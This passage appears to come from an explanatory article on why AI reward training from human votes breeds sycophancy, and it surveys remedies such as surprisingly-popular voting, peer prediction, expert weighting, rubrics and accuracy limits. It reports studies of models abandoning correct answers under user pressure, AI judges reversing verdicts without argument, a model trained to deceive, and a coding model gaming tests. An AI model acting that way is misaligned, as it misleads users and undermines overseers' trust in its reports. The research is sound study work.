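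The episode is a real case of a crowd's approval outweighing better judgement. But OpenAI is the only source for most of what happened inside the company, and its account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. The episode also fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the response. Users who press a thumbs-up button, though, are playing at Keynes's first degree, because they report their own reaction and gain nothing by guessing what anyone else will press. OpenAI came closer to the second degree when it released the model that its trial suggested most users would like.

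Later models still drop correct answers when users object. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, taken from different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped a correct answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did so to some extent. When the user named an alternative, most of these further-trained versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training includes imitation of example responses as well as preference training, so votes may not be the only cause.

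### Mistaken raters and raters who hide what they know

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who preferred the wrong response, misjudged it or had no firm opinion. Little of it suggests that people recognised the right response and voted against it to match a crowd, as Keynes's mechanism requires. Wen and colleagues paid for correct verdicts, and the people in Chen and colleagues' data were rating answers to their own prompts. Hosking and colleagues recruited only workers whose previous clients had approved all their work. Such workers have a reason to please a client, but a client who asks about factual errors presumably wants to hear about them.

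The closest evidence of a concealed opinion comes from AI judges. Wu had 15 language models choose between two responses, then calmly told each that it had chosen the other one. Nine of the 15 almost never accepted this, which suggests that they could retrieve their own verdict. Some relied on their written reasons to do so. When DeepSeek-R1 was made to give its initial verdict without reasons, it accepted the false claim 51.7 per cent of the time, up from 1.5 per cent.

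Wu also stated the models' choices correctly but told them that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the thirteen models that completed this test properly, the median model changed its choice 91.4 per cent of the time. Like the investor who values a share at 30 but won't pay 25, these judges acted against their own earlier estimate. But they were responding to one person's stated opinion, with no crowd to predict and no reward for agreeing. Changing one's mind when someone objects can be reasonable, but the objection in this test contained no argument.

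Votes alone can't show whether raters missed an error or noticed it and hid their judgment. Suppose that only three of ten raters notice the error about summer, and all ten vote honestly. The vote is 70/30 for the polished response. Now suppose that eight notice it, but five of those eight vote for the polished response because they expect the others to. The vote is again 70/30, and a reward model fitted to it would learn the same gap in reward between the two responses.

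An experiment could tell the two cases apart by having comparable groups vote on pairs with known answers, paying one group a flat rate and the other for matching colleagues. Under flat pay, the plain response would get three votes in the first case and eight in the second. None of the studies of misconceptions, confidence or persuasive errors varied pay in this way. The closest is the 2011 experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen, but its workers analysed a website's content rather than choosing between a polished falsehood and a plain truth.

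## Changes that make the reward follow correctness

When most raters miss an error, reanalysing their votes won't reveal it, so a remedy has to add new information. A reward model that predicts disagreement can flag the pair about summer, and an agreement penalty can cancel a bias towards the user's belief, but someone still has to find out which response is right. Developers can ask raters a further question, compare answers, rely on better-informed people, or base the reward on something checkable instead of on preferences.

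### Asking raters what others will choose

The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but most people say yes when asked whether it is Philadelphia, because they know Philadelphia as a large, historic city in the state. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to recover the right answer from such a crowd. The organiser asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more support than people predicted. People who said yes to Philadelphia expected almost everyone to agree, while people who said no expected to be in the minority. The average prediction for yes was therefore too high, so the method chose no, the correct answer.

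Suppose a developer asks raters both questions about the pair on summer. On average, the raters expect 80 per cent to choose the polished response, but only 70 per cent do. The plain response wins because it gets 30 per cent of the votes, more than the 20 per cent the raters expected.

Suppose polished responses get 90 per cent of votes when they are sound and 70 per cent when they contain an error. Raters know these figures and at first think the two cases equally likely. A rater who votes for the polished response then puts the chance that it is sound at 56 per cent, and expects 81 per cent of the others to choose it. A rater who votes for the plain one puts that chance at 25 per cent, and expects 75 per cent of the others to choose the polished one. All predictions fall between 70 and 90 per cent because no rater is certain whether the polished response is sound. The actual vote is therefore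 higher than the predictions if the response is sound and lower if it contains an error.

Entrants in Keynes's contest vote according to their estimate of average opinion. Under this rule, raters vote for the answer they themselves think is best and report their estimate of average opinion separately. The organiser then uses those estimates to correct the crowd's error.

Asking raters how confident they are would not be enough. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two-thirds of people say yes with 67 per cent confidence and one-third say no with 83 per cent confidence. The right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. The responses differ only in how people predict others will answer. On average, they expect 81 per cent to say yes to the first question and 42 per cent to the second.

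The researchers tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged from photographs, and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. The average art professional had a 30 per cent chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and the majority vote counted that shared knowledge once for each of them.

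The gain was 48 per cent on state capitals but 14 per cent on general knowledge. The general-knowledge study was the only one to use workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. These workers probably resemble preference raters more than dermatologists do. The average prediction was close to an even split on 81 per cent of the study's questions, and people who find prediction hard may answer 50 per cent. If more than a third of raters did that for the pair about summer, and the rest still predicted 80 per cent, the average prediction would fall below 70 per cent and the polished response would win again.

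More recent results from the same marketplace are better. For *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) collected 12,384 responses from 1,152 people who ranked countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by auction price. Most also predicted what others would say. The researchers tried to rebuild the true ranking of 36 or 50 items from votes on four or five at a time. In one format with five items, a standard voting rule using only the votes reached a correlation of 0.41 with the true ranking, and adding predictions raised it to 0.92. In a format with four items, adding predictions raised the same rule's correlation from 0.40 to 0.62. The researchers suggest using such data to train reward models, though their benchmarks cover rankings with known answers, not chatbot responses.

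Preference data would pose two further problems. Developers usually collect only one vote per pair, so they would have no vote share to compare with the predictions. The rule also suits only questions with a factual answer. If 70 per cent of raters like the longer of two accurate responses but expected 80 per cent to, the rule would pick the shorter one for no good reason. Zhang and colleagues found that taste or unclear prompts contributed to most of the disagreements they examined. Applying the rule to every pair would therefore overturn many harmless majorities, so someone has to decide beforehand which pairs are about facts.

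### Raters who want their side to win

The rule also depends on honest predictions. Riley (2015), in *Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds*, considers three judges at a debate between Harvard and a team of prison inmates. Each judge favours the better team 40 per cent of the time if it is Harvard and 90 per cent if it is the inmates. A majority vote picks the better team 66 per cent of the time, and comparing votes with predictions raises this to 75 per cent.

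But a judge who wants Harvard to win can predict that nobody else will support Harvard, which lowers the share of votes that Harvard needs. If everyone does the same for their own side, the result is the same as a majority vote. For the pair about summer, the seven raters who like the polished response would predict no support for it, and the other three would predict full support. The average prediction would be 30 per cent, so the polished response would look surprisingly popular with 70 per cent of the votes.

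Riley proves that any rule that always names a winner, favours no option or voter, and gives nobody a reason to misreport must agree with the majority, except in odd cases where a voter has ruled out something that actually happened. Rules that choose partly at random can use predictions, but the best of them in Riley's numerical search did not use them either.

Predictions can still help if some raters are honest. Riley suggests adjusting the vote by a fraction of the gap between the median prediction and 50 per cent. With a fraction of 0.8 and a median prediction of 80 per cent, the polished response's share falls from 70 per cent to 70 − 0.8 × 30 = 46 per cent, so it loses. In a simulation with 50 honest voters, a closely related rule was wrong 13.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for majority rule. If everyone is strategic, both rules give the same result as a majority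 vote, so there is little risk in trying them.

Payments can also encourage raters to vote honestly. Prelec and colleagues point to the Bayesian truth serum, a payment scheme that rewards accurate predictions and scores each answer by the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. The plain response would score ln(30/20), or about 0.41, and the polished one ln(70/80), or about −0.13. An informed rater would therefore earn more by voting honestly, but would earn less by doing so if paid for matching a colleague. Riley warns that the scheme is easy to manipulate if people care about the result as well as the money.

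### Scoring answers by what they reveal about other answers

Peer prediction applies a related idea directly to language models by rewarding a model when its answer helps predict another model's answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a separate language model as the predictor. If the predictor gives the second model's answer a probability of 0.2 at first and 0.4 after reading the first model's answer, the first model scores ln(0.4/0.2), or 0.69. If a misleading first answer lowers the probability to 0.1, the first model scores −0.69.

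The two answers need not match, because a correct answer can help to predict an incorrect one. For example, someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest answers form an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. With large and varied groups of models, this holds approximately even if their starting beliefs differ.

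To test the method in training, the researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, using 50,000 false answers. Then, without using the answer key, they trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter AI judge worked less well. This is good evidence that the method can undo deception, but weaker evidence that it adds knowledge, because the same training made little difference to an ordinary model.

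Qiu and colleagues don't compare their scores directly with majority voting, which they consider unsuitable for long answers and useless when two models disagree. The closest comparison is with a consistency-based method. The figures below are correlations between each method's scores and answer correctness, for predictors or judges of different sizes.

| Method | 135 million parameters | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
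|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Consistency | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| AI judge | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction works best with a small predictor. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak predictor can't work out the answer alone, so it gains more from an honest answer and loses more from a false one. When a 7-billion-parameter model was available, an ordinary AI judge was the better choice in this study. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied widely by field, at 0.75 in physics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

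In one experiment with four models, deceptive answers scored higher once at least half of the models were deceptive. A much smaller predictor gave better results, but they were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. Honest mistakes are even harder to catch. If most of the models have learned the myth that the Earth's distance from the Sun causes summer, an answer that repeats it also helps to predict the next answer.

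### Weighting models by how often they agree

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, tested the surprisingly popular rule on groups of AI models. They used many questions to work out how often each model's answers matched the others', instead of asking the models for predictions. The rule did worse than a majority vote. In a simulation with two possible answers and four models that were right 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time, the rule chose the right answer 79.9 per cent of the time, compared with 85.1 per cent for a majority vote and 90.5 per cent for an inverse version of the rule.

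For questions with two answers, the surprisingly popular rule becomes a weighted vote in which a model's weight is its average rate of disagreement with the others. The inverse rule uses its average rate of agreement instead. If models make independent mistakes and are right more often than not, the best ones agree with the others most, so the inverse rule favours them. But when most models in a group share a misconception, it favours those models.

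Ai and colleagues also estimated each model's accuracy from its agreement with the others and weighted its vote accordingly. With four fairly strong models, this method gave the best results on two of the three datasets below and tied with the inverse rule on the third.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Weighted by estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (which response is preferred) | 72.2% | 73.7% |
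| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| ARMMAN (which mothers will leave a health programme) | 85.2% | 85.8% |
| MMLU questions where two or more models chose the same wrong answer | 17.2% | 24.8% |

On UltraFeedback, "accuracy" means matching the dataset's preference labels, so a method could score higher by reproducing the labellers' mistakes. MMLU has an answer key. The questions in its last row are the most similar to the pair about summer, and weighting helped most on them, but three-quarters of the answers were still wrong.

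### Giving experts more say

A developer who knows how accurate each rater is can give more weight to the better ones. Ai and colleagues prove that if raters err independently and choose between two options, the best weight for each vote is proportional to ln(x / (1 − x)), where x is the rater's accuracy. A rater who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41. If the three raters who caught the error about summer are right 90 per cent of the time and the other seven are right 60 per cent of the time, the plain response wins by 6.6 to 2.8.

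The experts are hard to identify. A developer can test raters on questions with known answers, but checking how often they agree with the majority is cheaper. In the earlier mix of ordinary and deceptive pairs, a large group's majority is right about the ordinary pairs, which make up four-fifths of the total, and wrong about the deceptive ones. An expert who is right about 95 per cent of all pairs agrees with that majority 77 per cent of the time. A typical rater, who is right about only 70 per cent, agrees with it 78 per cent of the time, so weighting raters by agreement gives the typical rater slightly more weight than the expert.

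The same risk arises when developers choose an AI judge. For a data visualisation project, *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) picked the judge whose rankings best matched the consensus of four experienced annotators, then treated its verdicts as a stand-in for the truth. It first checked that the annotators agreed with one another, which guards against careless annotators but not against a mistake they all make.

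Expert labels are also expensive, so developers want to use them where they matter most. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study how to use a small number of these labels to correct an AI judge before training against it. If experts label only typical responses from the current model, they can miss rare errors that training will make common. Suppose the model makes an error in one of every thousand responses, and the judge scores those responses 2 points above the good ones. After training at β = 5, about 96 per cent of responses would contain the error. An expert who read a hundred typical responses before training would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the error at all.

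Dandapanthula and colleagues instead choose responses for review from a policy already trained against the uncorrected judge, giving extra weight to the rarer ones. In their simplified model, experts must label more typical responses as the error becomes rarer, but the number of chosen responses they must label does not grow. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, the problem persisted with labels on typical responses but was reduced with labels on the chosen ones. The theory assumes that the judge is never very far from the truth, which the researchers admit developers usually can't verify. Developers also still have to decide who counts as an expert, and there may be no experts on matters such as the tone of a letter.

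### Checks that don't depend on votes

A developer doesn't need human preference ratings when a program can check the work. Tests can check software, and a proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. A popular mistake gets no reward unless the person who wrote the check made it too.

People still have to use judgement in choosing what to check. Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to satisfy two simple tests without writing more correct programs. A proof checker doesn't check whether the theorem is the one the user wanted. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that being able to check an answer doesn't settle how much to reward it, or whether to reward style and length as well. For the question about summer, a program could easily mark a multiple-choice answer, but not the clarity of an explanation.

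For open-ended work, many developers now use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge marks one at a time. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a paper on essay marking, gives the usual formula:

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

A rubric for the question about summer might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | Polished response | Plain response |
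|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the tilt of the Earth's axis as the cause | 5 | No | Yes |
| Makes no false claim about the seasons | 5 | No | Yes |
| Mentions longer days | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Is friendly and well laid out | 3 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.33 | 0.80 |

Even a judge that believed the myth and overlooked the false claim would give the polished response only 0.67. But if the rubric had left out the first two criteria, the polished response would score 1 and the plain one 0.4. The result depends mostly on who wrote the rubric and what they knew.

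A language model often writes the rubric, sometimes after seeing the crowd's preferences. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a model reads seven responses to a query, already ordered from best to worst, and writes three to five weighted criteria. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a model drafts five candidate rubrics for each preference pair, and a second step checks whether a rubric supports the original preference. If raters had chosen the polished response about summer, this check would count against a rubric that asked for the right explanation, so the reward would still follow the raters' votes even though it was based on written criteria.

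Rubrics written without the votes can have a different fault. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), criteria that a model writes from memory may be well formed but have little to do with the facts of the task or the ways answers go wrong. It proposes having the model do research before writing the criteria.

A policy can also learn to satisfy the judge without serving the purpose of the criteria. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Rubric Curriculum RL* by changing the criteria during training and having the judge compare responses instead of scoring each alone. Their model's score on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, rose by 14.6 per cent. In creative writing, people preferred their model to the original 70.5 per cent of the time.

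### Accuracy as a minimum standard

A weighted rubric lets an answer's charm make up for its falsehood if charm has enough weight. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose a stricter approach, in which developers would train AI systems for competence only within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Approval could not compensate for breaking any of these limits, and a system that couldn't satisfy all of them would decline the request. People's differing values would still decide many real trade-offs and matters such as tone.

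The polished response about summer fails this standard no matter how many raters like it. Kazeev and Phan argue that people say they want accurate answers but reward the ones that feel right, and that developers should act on what people say they want. They would measure accuracy by forecasting scores and by calibration, meaning that claims a model makes with 90 per cent confidence should be true nine times in ten. These measures don't depend on approval, but they assess a model over many questions. To reject one false paragraph about the Sun during training, a developer would still need a judge that can identify it as false.

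Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that even competence depends on which goal is chosen. Advice about education could aim at higher earnings, independence or civic harmony, and they leave that choice to users. They also warn that a system rewarded only for results might learn that overstating confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to follow it. They therefore make honesty a limit rather than one more factor to weigh.

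### What developers use now

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, says it has stopped using the usual kind of reward model, which gives a single score learned from extensive human feedback. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the company uses rubrics and a judge that reasons about each response before scoring it.

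That judge is the policy itself, which DeepSeek trains to judge and answer at the same time. The company still uses a small, varied set of human annotations and says that the model's own reasoning extends them to other tasks. A policy that can correctly explain why summers are warm could therefore reject the polished response even if most people would choose it. But a policy that had learned the myth would probably approve its own mistake, with few human annotations to contradict it.

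Other developers seem to be moving in the same direction. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data preparation of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, though it notes that developers often document them only in part. The criteria it lists for GLM-5 in chat and role-play include creativity, coherence and expressiveness. These are largely matters of taste, and a response can meet all of them and still be factually wrong.

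Some methods combine the approaches. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which basing the reward on checkable answers for some problems and on rubric scores for others worked better than using either alone. It also describes Writing-Zero, a creative-writing system whose judge compares two texts according to stated principles. As with a rubric, someone has to choose those principles.

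All four models in the survey come from Chinese developers, so they are a poor guide to how much OpenAI, Anthropic or Google still rely on rewards trained on people's votes. Preferences also still influence training without a reward model if the rubrics come from ranked responses or the judge was trained on earlier votes.
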